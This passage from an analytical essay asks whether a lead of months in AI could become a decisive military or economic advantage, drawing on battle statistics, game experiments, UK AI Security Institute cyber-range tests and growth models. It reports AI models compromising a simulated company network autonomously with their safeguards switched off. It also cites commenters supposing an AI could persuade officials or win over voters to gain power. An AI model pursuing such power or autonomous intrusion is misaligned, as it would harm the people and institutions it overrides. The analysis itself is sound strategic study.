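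In the main example of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a contest function to divide profits between two companies, so the leader gets a larger share instead of everything. They measure each company's technology by how long the company has been in the race, which makes every lead a time lead. Developing the technology further also raises the risk of a disaster that ends all profits.

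Each company in this model weighs how fast further development would increase its profits against the risk of disaster. If each can see immediately when the other stops, the race can't continue once the risk exceeds the growth in profits that a company would expect if its rival stopped. With the difference form applied to time, that growth is $k/2$ for two equal companies. If an extra year of development multiplies a company's odds by 2.7, $k$ is 1 per year. The companies could then keep going until the risk was as high as 0.5 per year, which means a 39 percent chance of disaster within a year if the risk stayed at that level. Doubling the decisiveness $k$ would double the risk at which they had to stop.

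The same dependence appears in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which estimates the chance of catastrophe when AI laboratories compete. The paper assumes that racing laboratories devote 50 percent of their resources to research and sets the decisiveness at the value that produces this share, so the decisiveness is not measured. Assuming a share of 25 percent gives a decisiveness of 0.061 and a 66 percent chance of catastrophe, while assuming 75 percent gives 0.082 and 79 percent. Without the contest, the chance of catastrophe is about 12 percent in both cases.

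## What battles, games and AI tests show about those formulas

Nobody has measured decisiveness for a contest over AI, but economists have estimated it for land battles. Hwang, who proposed the general formula that contains both the ratio and difference forms, fitted all three formulas to 315 battles from seventeenth-century European wars. The ratio form fits the battles clearly better than the difference form.

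### Armies in the seventeenth century and the Second World War

The battles come from Bodart's 1908 catalogue, which gives the winner, the loser and the number of men on each side. Hwang chose one army at random from each battle and estimated how its chance of winning depended on the size of both armies. He also allowed for differences between particular armies and wars.

| Formula | Estimate | Log-likelihood | Results predicted correctly |
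|---|---|---|---|
| Difference form | $k$ = 0.00002 per soldier | −200.8 | 65.4% |
| Ratio form | $m$ = 0.70 | −188.2 | 67.6% |
| General formula | $\rho$ = 1.13 | −188.1 | 67.3% |

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a fitted formula assigns to the observed results, so a value closer to zero means a better fit. A gap of 12.6 means the observed results are about 300,000 times as probable under the ratio form as under the difference form.

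Yet the ratio form predicts only seven more battles correctly, 213 compared with 206. Both formulas give the larger army the better chance if the troops are equally good, so they usually predict the same winner but with different probabilities. The ratio form gives the larger army a 62 percent chance whether it has 10,000 men against 5,000 or 60,000 against 30,000. The difference form gives it 52 percent in the first case and 64 percent in the second.

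In the general formula, the estimate of $\rho$ has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.70 to 1.55. This interval includes 1, the ratio form, but excludes 0, the difference form, and 0.5, which resembles the random version of Lanchester's square law.

An exponent of 0.70 means that numbers helped, but not very much. With equally good troops, an army that outnumbered its enemy nine to one would have won 82 percent of the time.

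Hwang's second dataset has 188 observations from the Second World War, compiled by Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel who built a large database of historical battles. Here the exponent is 3.42, and the ratio form predicts 84 percent of the results correctly. A side with a two-to-one advantage would win 91 percent of the time, and a side with a 10 percent advantage would win 58 percent.

These data can't show which formula is better, because they give only the ratio of the two sides' combat power and the difference form needs the amounts themselves. The evidence for the ratio form over the difference form therefore comes only from one century of European warfare. The published version of the work, Hwang's *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (2012), uses the same two sets of battles.

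Hwang took the higher exponent as a sign that being slightly stronger mattered far more in the Second World War. That may be right, but the two estimates also measure strength differently. Bodart counted men, while Dupuy's combat power is a calculated score that includes weapons and circumstances such as terrain. If strength depends on guns and position as well as men, a count of men is a noisy measure of it, and that noise pulls the estimated exponent towards zero. The exponent for the modern battles may also be too high, because the people who scored them already knew who had won.

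### The same exponents as time leads

If strength grew as fast as METR's time horizons, the two exponents would imply these leads for a 99 percent chance of winning:

| Exponent | Ratio of strength needed | Lead with a 7-month doubling time | Lead with a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (seventeenth century) | 685 to 1 | 66 months | 34 months |
| 3.42 (Second World War) | 3.8 to 1 | 14 months | 7 months |

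The choice of war changes the answer by a factor of almost five, more than the recent acceleration in AI does. At the faster pace, the 95 percent intervals are 25 to 51 months for the lower exponent and 5 to 11 months for the higher one.

For the American lead of three to nine months in late 2026, the lower exponent gives a 60 to 77 percent chance of winning and the higher one gives 88 to 99.7 percent. These figures are only illustrations, because the exponents describe armies with muskets or tanks, and no evidence links a doubling of an AI model's time horizon to a doubling of an army's size.

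A battle is also much smaller than a war. If a war goes to the side that wins most of 11 independent battles, an army that wins 62 percent of its battles would win 79 percent of its wars. For a two-to-one advantage, this is like raising the exponent from 0.70 to about 2. Real battles are not independent. The loser of one usually has fewer men for the next, which would make the war even more decisive, but the loser may also find allies or raise a new army.

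Commanders' choices also distort the estimates. A badly outnumbered general can often retreat, so those who stay and fight are more likely to have good troops or a strong position. This selection, which also affects the statistics on nuclear crises, makes numbers look less important than they would be against an enemy that could not avoid the fight. Reinforcements can make numbers look more important. If a general stops sending men into a battle that is already lost, the winning army will look larger in the records partly because it was winning.

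### Leadership, tactics and weapons

Troop numbers are only one part of an army's strength. *On the Production of Victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2002) used Dupuy's database to estimate what affected an attacker's chance of success in battles between 1600 and 1973. It calculated these effects at the average force ratio of about 2.2 attackers per defender.

| Attacker's advantage | Change in the chance of success |
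|---|---|
| Better leadership | +45 points |
| Better morale | +27 points |
| Better intelligence | +26 points |
| Better logistics | +20 points |
| Surprise | +14 points |
| One more attacker per defender | +5 points |
| Better technology | −6 points, not distinguishable from zero |

Rotte and Schmidt concluded that numerical superiority remained crucial throughout the period, despite the emphasis on technology in other recent work. Still, the effect of numbers is small compared with that of leadership. If the two sides were otherwise even, the ratio form would need an exponent just under 0.5 to produce the same five-point gain. That exponent is much closer to the seventeenth-century estimate than to 3.42, although leadership and the other factors in the calculation may account for some of the effect of numbers.

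The large figure for leadership may be inflated, because historians scored leadership after the battle and winning tends to make a general look good.

The data suggest that modest technological leads rarely decided a battle by themselves. Armies that fought each other in these centuries mostly had weapons from the same generation, so the records contain few large leads. The data therefore can't be used to test Kokotajlo's claim that Germany in 1939 could have beaten the world of 1910.

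According to The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), the political scientist Stephen Biddle sorted existing theories of victory into three groups. They explain victory by superior numbers, superior technology or "force employment", the doctrine and tactics an army uses. The first group covers population, economic output and military spending as well as troops, and most comparisons of national computing power would belong there.

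Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) argues that force employment, meaning how armies use their troops and weapons, has been pivotal since about 1900. By 1914, firepower had become so lethal that troops could no longer cross open ground in large groups and survive. Armies that learned to disperse, use cover and coordinate movement with suppressing fire lost far fewer men to the same weapons. Biddle calls this way of fighting the modern system.

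One of the book's cases is Operation Goodwood in July 1944. British armoured divisions attacked the German line near Caen with more tanks, more guns and control of the air, but failed to break through. Biddle attributes much of the failure to the depth of the German defence and poor coordination between British tanks and infantry.

If Biddle is right, no single exponent describes modern war. A lead in weapons would help a great deal against an army that exposes itself and much less against one that has mastered the modern system. Two countries with the same ratio of strength to their opponents could then have very different chances of winning. But force employment is hard to judge before a war, so the theory is easier to use for explaining results than for predicting them.

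Dupuy also wrote, in a passage that The Dupuy Institute reproduces, that no new weapon had altered the balance of power until an army built a new tactical system around it. His examples of such systems include Napoleon's methods and the German blitzkrieg of 1940. On this view, a six-month lead would be worth little if an army needed several years to reorganise. Dupuy allowed one exception, nuclear weapons. Writers on decisive advantage disagree about whether AI would be another.

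Air power provides some evidence on the other side. *Air superiority and battlefield victory* (2020) examines the decisive battles of conventional wars between 1932 and 2003 and finds that a side that controlled the air was significantly more likely to win both the battle and the war. Control of the air is an advantage in one field that makes everything else an army does easier, much like the "tall" advantage that Kokotajlo discussed with a reader. But a country may control the air because it is richer or already winning, so the correlation doesn't show how much the aircraft contributed to victory.

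### Battles in an online game

Historical records seldom show exactly what each side committed to a battle. Mildenberger and Pietri (2018) avoided this problem in *How does size matter for military success?* by studying EVE Online, a science-fiction game in which hundreds of thousands of players build spaceships, trade and fight. Using data from the game's developer, they identified 19,229 battles in January 2011, about 60 times as many as in the seventeenth-century set.

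The game suits this work better than a typical laboratory experiment. A player who loses a ship loses the hours spent earning it, and the game's currency can be bought with real money. The developer also records the value of each side's forces in that currency, so a few expensive warships and a swarm of cheap ones can be measured on the same scale, which a count of soldiers doesn't allow.

Mildenberger and Pietri compared four formulas. One was the ratio form and two used absolute differences, including Hirshleifer's difference form. The fourth, which Beviá and Corchón had proposed in 2015, uses the *relative* difference, and it fitted best. A simple version is

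$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \beta\,\frac{x-y}{x+y},$$

with $p$ held at 0 or 1 if the formula would take it any further.

Despite its name, the relative difference depends only on the ratio of the two forces. It is one third both for 10 ships against 5 and for 1,000 against 500. When $\beta$ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to $x/(x+y)$, which is the ratio form with an exponent of 1. In the game, as in the seventeenth-century battles, what matters is therefore the relative size of the forces rather than their absolute size.

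The two formulas differ when forces are very unequal, because a finite advantage can make victory certain in the relative difference form but not in the ratio form. If $\beta$ were 1 in the relative difference form, a side with twice its rival's forces would win 83 percent of the time, and a side with three times as much would always win. A three-to-one advantage is about 1.6 doublings, or a lead of under six months if strength doubled every 3.6 months. A formula of this kind would make it much more plausible that a short lead could give a decisive advantage, but it is unknown whether it also describes wars.

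A month of a game is a poor model of a war between states for other reasons too. All the players had access to the same technology, so the data can be used to compare forces of different sizes but not different generations of technology. Players who lost ships in a battle could build new ones the next day. They could also wait until they had an overwhelming advantage before attacking, so the problem of chosen battles remains. Because the software doesn't identify a winner, the researchers had to decide what counted as a battle and who had won it.

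### Computing power and skill at a board game

AI researchers can vary strength directly, which historians can't do. In 2021 Andy Jones trained many programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The programs learned by playing against themselves, with different amounts of computing power and on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9.

Where extra computing power improved play, a program with twice as much as its opponent won about two-thirds of its games. That corresponds to an exponent of about 1. Jones also measured a gain of roughly 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.25. At these exponents, a ninefold advantage like the American one would win 90 to 94 percent of games.

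Jones noticed that the two-thirds figure matches a simple game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. The research race that Jia and colleagues describe follows the same arithmetic.

The relationship held only in the middle of the range. Programs with very little computing power played almost at random, so doubling it hardly helped. Programs that played perfectly could not improve with more. The computing power needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold with each step in board size, so an amount that was more than enough on a small board could be far too little on a larger one. Having nine times an opponent's computing power could therefore be a large advantage or none, depending on how close both players were to perfect play.

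Jones's programs were tiny by today's standards, and Hex has fixed rules and no hidden information. The experiment is useful mainly as an example of a ratio formula emerging when AI systems compete directly. It doesn't show that computing power has the same exponent in diplomacy or war, where nobody knows what perfect play would be or how far current play is from it.

### A sudden change in cyberattacks

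Recent cybersecurity tests produced a much sharper result. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, the two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

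The network, called Zero Energy, had stronger protection than the institute's earlier ones, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. But the test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated \$50.

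A model that succeeds in all 12 of its runs could still have a true success rate as low as 78 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. If Sol also had 12 attempts and failed them all, its true rate could be as high as 22 percent. Even if the true rates were 22 and 78 percent, the odds of success would have risen about twelvefold from one model to the next.

Other tests show smaller improvements between the same generations of models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of security tasks. The last column gives the change in the odds of success.

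| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 10.5 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | – |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9 |

CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan a complete attack and recover from mistakes. The newer model did about twice as well on it as the older one. On Zero Energy, the older model failed every attempt and the newer one succeeded every time. Neither model solved any of FrontierCyber's elite challenges, so the newer model's extra ability made no difference to the score there.

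In a long attack, steady improvement in a model's reliability at each step can produce a jump in its overall success rate. The institute's earlier network, The Last Ones, required 32 steps. If a single failure ends the attack, a model with a 90 percent chance of completing each step will succeed 3 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, the success rate rises to 72 percent, and at 99.9 percent it reaches 97 percent. Real models can retry a failed step, so their success rate probably rises less steeply.

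Some results changed less abruptly. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck. The later version was also the first model to complete the institute's simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

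UK AISI found that Mythos Preview also got further on these earlier networks with more computing power per attempt, and it was still improving at the largest budget tested. A country with more chips could therefore get more from the same model, as the argument for ratios predicts. These results don't show whether Sol would have completed Zero Energy with a larger budget.

For a contest between states, the Zero Energy result is most relevant to thresholds. A country whose best model matched GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed against this network every time, while a rival with GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded every time. On broader tests, the two countries' models would have differed by a factor of two or three. A lead of one model generation could therefore decide whether an attack is possible, at least until the follower releases its next model or the defender repairs the network.

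But Zero Energy was a fixed target, and a real opponent would respond. A defender could use its own models to find weaknesses first, watch for intruders and disconnect machines during an attack. The attacker's chance of success would depend on both sides' capabilities. Researchers would need to run the same attacks against defenders with weaker, equal and stronger models, and record how the success rate changed, to estimate decisiveness for cyber conflict.

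## Whether military and industrial power grows as fast as research

Any calculation of the required lead from METR's time horizons assumes that a country's strength grows as fast as its AI models improve. But armies also need factories, weapons and trained people, which may increase in number much more slowly. The more slowly they increase, the less advantage a country gains from a lead of a few months.

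The next table uses the two exponents Hwang estimated from real battles and varies only how long strength takes to double. METR's latest doubling time for time horizons is 3.6 months, and one estimate for a fully automated economy is a year. According to Forethought, countries in recent history have doubled their output roughly every 30 years.

| Doubling time of strength | Ratio from a six-month lead | Lead for a 99% chance, exponent 3.42 | Lead for a 99% chance, exponent 0.70 |
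|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.2 | 7 months | 34 months |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 23 months | 9.5 years |
| 30 years | 1.01 | 58 years | 284 years |

A lead of months can be decisive if military and industrial power grows as fast as research. If power grows at the pace of an ordinary economy instead, a six-month lead makes a country about 1 percent stronger, and the existing ratio of factories, chips and weapons matters far more than the lead.

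### Research time and building time

Kokotajlo's claim that a 30-year lead shrinks to three years when progress is ten times as fast applies one speed-up to everything. Suppose instead that a share $r$ of the 30 years goes into research and the rest into building, and that research becomes $s_R$ times as fast and building $s_B$ times as fast. The lead needed is then

$$T_{\text{needed}} = 30\left(\frac{r}{s_R} + \frac{1-r}{s_B}\right)\text{ years}.$$

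If research and building each take 15 years, making research ten times as fast cuts the research time to 1.5 years. If building keeps its old pace, it still takes 15 years, so the total falls from 30 years to 16.5.

| Speed of research | Speed of building | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times | 3 years |
| 10 times | 2 times | 9 years |
| 10 times | Unchanged | 16.5 years |
| 100 times | Unchanged | 15.2 years |

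Once research is fast, making it faster hardly shortens the lead needed, because building still takes time. Even if research took no time, building would have to be more than 20 times as fast for a nine-month lead to be enough.

The even split between research and building is an assumption. If building took a tenth of the 30 years, a tenfold speed-up in research alone would cut the requirement to 5.7 years. If building took nine tenths, the requirement would fall only to 27.3 years. Nobody has measured building's share, and it surely differs between a cyberweapon and a fleet.

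In Kokotajlo's model, a decisive lead is 900 ideas at any pace of research. This result also no longer holds if building is slow, since a lead of 16.5 years at 300 ideas a year is 4,950 ideas.

### When a temporary advantage lasts long enough to use

A leader can use a temporary advantage only if its rival takes longer to catch up than the leader needs to act. It is easy to misjudge this by using the date when the rival's research catches up instead of the date when its forces do. Suppose a leader's AI designs a new drone that takes two years to put into service, and the rival has an equally good design six months after the leader does. The rival's research catches up eighteen months before the leader has any drones. But if the rival also needs two years to put its drone into service, the leader will be the only one with such drones for six months.

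Let $\tau$ be the rival's delay in research, $b_L$ and $b_F$ the time the leader and follower need to build, and $u$ the time the leader needs to use the finished weapons. The condition is

$$\tau + b_F - b_L > u.$$

If both sides take equally long to build the drone, slow building delays the leader's advantage without shortening it. But if the follower can build it in one year while the leader needs two, the follower will have drones six months before the leader, despite designing them later. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss a similar possibility, that an authoritarian state could lose the race to human-level AI but win the industrial one.

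The size of the advantage during those six months also depends on production. If each country makes 1,000 drones a month, the leader has 6,000 when the rival gets its first. Five years after the leader's first drone, the leader has 60,000 and the rival has 54,000. The absolute gap is still 6,000, but the ratio is only about 1.1. To benefit from a large ratio, the leader would have to act early, when it has the fewest drones, or expand production faster than its rival.

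### How long building takes now

Even the richest military gets new weapons slowly. Major American weapon programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO, the agency that audits the US government for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* repeated the 12-year average in December 2026. The Pentagon has a faster route for prototypes and early deployment, but even that allows five years, and some programmes have entered it with technology that was not ready.

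Besides building, a programme's 12 years include design and testing, which better AI could shorten. The figures also describe a peacetime bureaucracy working on its most complicated projects. A country that feared losing a war would probably accept simpler weapons and more risk.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study of whether an early lead in AI could become permanent, used construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. Even the fastest of these data centres takes 15 months, longer than the highest late-2026 estimate of the American lead, which is nine months. At these speeds, a country that started building on the day of a breakthrough would finish after its rival had comparable AI, which the rival could then use to design countermeasures.

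### Factories that build themselves

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) makes the best quantitative case that building would speed up too. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, assumes an AI that can do any cognitive work people can do, at a competitive cost. Such an AI could also control robots. A \$30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a person paid \$30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

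Binder then uses American government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. An economy that can make its own robot workers can keep reinvesting its output in more mines, factories and robots. Today that would be pointless, because nobody would be available to staff the extra factories. The tables imply that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its physical output in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, production would double every 20 months.

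By this estimate, a two-year head start means four times the production. If output doubles every year, a lead of three to nine months means 1.2 to 1.7 times the production. That is a real advantage, but much smaller than the one the same lead gives in METR's time horizons.

Yearly doubling is about 30 times as fast as the 30-year doubling of the past. If we treat this as a 30-fold speed-up in building and assume that research is 100 times as fast, the formula with an even split gives a required lead of just under eight months. The strongest version of Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends on fast factories as well as fast research.

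Those factories do not exist yet. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after human-level AI arrives, because the economy has few autonomous robots and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. During the first four years, a two-year head start would give the leader 1.4 times its rival's electricity generation, instead of 4 times.

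Binder regards the yearly figure as conservative in other ways, since it assumes that there is no new technology and that production methods are still designed for human workers. A few jobs that only people could do would not stop the growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

The calculation gives the fastest growth that the 2017 methods would allow, so it can't show that governments and companies would build such an economy. An EA Forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, made this objection, arguing that the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is.

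### Acting through software alone

A leader could avoid most of the delay of building new equipment by improving how it uses equipment it already has. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the Washington think tank SCSP, argues that armies able to update their software and tactics in near real time will beat those that rely on multi-year procurement. A better targeting program could reach thousands of drones in a day, so in this case the pace of research sets the pace of military improvement.

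But the army still needs the drones. SCSP itself treats drones and the industry that produces them as a true measure of a country's strategic depth. A software lead multiplies the value of existing forces, so it is worth most to a country that already has large forces.

Cyberattacks need even less equipment. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network took just over five hours, so a lead of several months leaves plenty of time for one. It is less clear whether breaking into networks would give the attacker lasting control. A commenter on Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* observed that software turns ideas into capability with unusually few resources, but that it must eventually produce some capability outside software to be a strategic threat.

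That capability might not be a weapon, since an AI could also persuade officials, win over voters or earn money to buy what it cannot build. Another commenter on the review therefore proposed treating economic power as an upper limit on the advantage needed. An AI that controlled more than half of world output could probably win by ordinary military force, while one very good at persuasion might need much less. Nobody knows how well such methods would work, so there is no comparable lower limit.

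### The exchange between Davidson and Kokotajlo

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about the timing of research and industry in the comments under Davidson's 2025 post on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Kokotajlo thought Davidson was too cautious in making this depend on a concerted effort to stop diffusion. He expected that China, or perhaps even Israel, could do it with a six-month lead if AI progressed as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, provided nobody attacked the country or cut off its trade.

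Kokotajlo's main reason was that followers would copy too slowly. Suppose the leader's AI makes technology advance 100 times as fast as usual. German engineers who took apart one of the leader's new robots would work at human speed, so they might need months or years to copy it, and by then the robot would be obsolete. Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying, since someone who copies starts with extra clues. Kokotajlo replied that it wouldn't if both sides had equally good AI, but that in his scenario the followers' AI would be six months older.

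Davidson accepted much of this. In a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead would be a gap of about six orders of magnitude in effective compute. Davidson compared it to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. Six orders of magnitude is almost 20 doublings, or one every nine days, a far larger gap than any six-month lead would give in 2026.

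Davidson replied that software progress would eventually level off. Once it did, Germany would have AI about as good as the leader's. If industry still had many years of fast growth ahead, Germany could use that AI to catch up, or at least to keep its share from collapsing.

Kokotajlo expected the two kinds of growth to overlap. He thought that by the time followers closed the six-month gap, the leader might already own more than half the world's productive capital, measured by its usefulness for further growth. It could then stop trading and outgrow everyone else. Davidson agreed that this would be enough, but was unsure that capital could double in under three months so soon after the burst of software progress.

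How fast a country's capital must double to match the rest of the world's depends on its starting share. If the rest of the world's capital stayed constant, a country with 25 percent of the total would have to triple its holdings. To do so in six months, it would have to double them about every four months. A country with 1 percent would have to double its holdings about every four weeks to catch up in the same time. Binder's yearly doubling is too slow for either, though Binder assumes existing technology and Kokotajlo does not. Kokotajlo put the chance that superintelligent AIs could go on to design and build something as radical as microscopic, self-replicating machines in under three months at between 5 and 50 percent. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 percent.

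Kokotajlo's example of Israel also shows how a large ratio in computing power can erase a lead in time. He first imagined Israel six months ahead with 5 percent of the world's computing power, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He then withdrew that version because he thought the United States would catch up quickly with so many more chips. He had to assume separately that catching up would still take six months.

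They also disagreed about companies that control essential technology. ASML, for example, could refuse the leader's terms and wait six months to deal with the follower. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader could hack ASML, buy it or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, since much of ASML's knowledge is on offline machines or in employees' heads. He also thought replacing its factories would take months even with much better AI. He considered sabotage Kokotajlo's strongest argument, because ASML would have no follower to wait for if the leader could keep everyone else from building comparable AI for years.

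Current construction times and Binder's slow first doubling favour Davidson's view. Kokotajlo could still be right if AI finds much faster ways to build, or if the leader has already automated much of its industry before the burst in software progress begins.

### How leaks and theft affect each measure

If research accelerates but leaks take as long as before, a follower that relies on leaks stays the same length of time behind, but the leader can build up more capability in that time. With a one-year delay, the leader has 3.3 times the follower's capability if capability doubles every seven months, and 10 times if it doubles every 3.6 months.

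Kokotajlo told Davidson that leaks might even slow down, because fewer people would know the important secrets as AI systems took over the research, and human spies would have nobody to recruit. Davidson expected ideas to spread mostly through published results and sales. Forethought points out that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph of performance against computing power, and that this graph made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

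If China stole the best American model, its lag in models would fall to zero that day. The United States would still have nine times as much computing power as China, which by Parrack's estimates would make its research about 3.1 times as fast if each country put all its chips into one project. After about nine months, China would be where the United States had been six months earlier, unless China stole the next model too.

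| Event | Time lead in models | Ratio of computing power | Lead in factories and weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower steals the best model | Disappears at once | Unchanged | Unchanged at first |
| Follower smuggles in chips | Unchanged at first | Falls | Unchanged at first |
| Leader sells robots abroad | Unchanged at first | Unchanged at first | Falls |

Because factories take time to build, a six-month lead in research does not quickly become military power. The same delay helps a leader that is already ahead in industry, because a follower cannot quickly copy its factories and would find them hard to steal.

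### Leads that converge and leads that compound

Sytsma's February 2026 RAND study examines whether a lead tends to shrink or grow by itself, rather than how large it is. It defines a decisive economic advantage as one in which the leader's gains keep producing further gains, until the follower can no longer restore the balance in a useful amount of time. This is narrower than Bostrom's concept because it doesn't imply that the leader could dominate anyone by force.

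The model follows a leader and a follower through three gaps, in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it and how much hardware they have. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. Let $x$ be the gap in quality and $z$ the gap in deployment. After the initial head start has ended, and while hardware is plentiful,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \rho x + \lambda_z z.$$

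Here $\beta$ measures how much the leader learns from deploying AI, and $\rho$ measures how much deployment increases as AI improves. When $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are negative, copying and saturated markets narrow the gap between the two sides. The leader's advantage then compounds only if $\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$.

Suppose both $\lambda$s are −0.2 and the leader starts 65 percent ahead in quality and deployment. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, the lead falls to 28 percent in about seven years. If both are 0.3, the lead grows to 170 percent over the same period and is still growing. A longer head start would make both leads larger, but the first would still shrink and the second would still grow.

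Sytsma describes three ways a lead can compound. In an intelligence explosion, better AI directly speeds up AI research, which makes $\lambda_x$ positive. In a development flywheel, using AI produces experience that improves it, which leads to more use. In the third, the leader spends its higher income on chips and data centres, which allow more deployment, more learning and more income. This loop can work even if the technology spreads freely, so a shortage of hardware can protect the leader instead of holding it back.

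Sytsma simulated thousands of combinations of assumptions over 20 years. The next table shows the results when investment responds quickly.

| Length of head start | Lead shrinks | Leader reaches 100 times the follower's income |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% |

A head start eight times as long makes extreme outcomes more common but hardly changes how often the lead shrinks. This follows largely from the equations, in which the size of a gap has little effect on whether it grows or shrinks. In Davidson's growth model, by contrast, size is crucial, because a bloc with more than half of world output outgrows the rest.

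The percentages depend heavily on the range chosen for $\lambda_x$, so they are not probabilities for the real world. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. In about 62 percent of the draws, AI progress therefore reinforces itself by assumption, and all of those draws satisfy the condition for a compounding lead. The upper end of the range comes from a rough calculation that assumes the follower cannot obtain a quarter of the leader's extra software progress.

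Of the runs that reached a hundredfold income gap, 96 percent included an intelligence explosion. The hardware loop produced 80 of the runs, and the flywheel alone produced only two. A newsletter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, although the fastest cases took about three years. Even with an intelligence explosion, most runs therefore took far longer than the months in which Kokotajlo expects the outcome to be settled.

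The slower mechanisms also leave the follower better able to respond. Sytsma tested a strict policy of denying the leader advanced chips and slowing its construction, starting when the leader had five times the follower's income. The policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with one. Starting earlier raised the 12 percent to about 25 percent.

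The model covers only two blocs, assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and leaves out military power. A country with 100 times its rival's income could afford far more weapons, but a rival with nuclear missiles on hidden submarines might still deter it.
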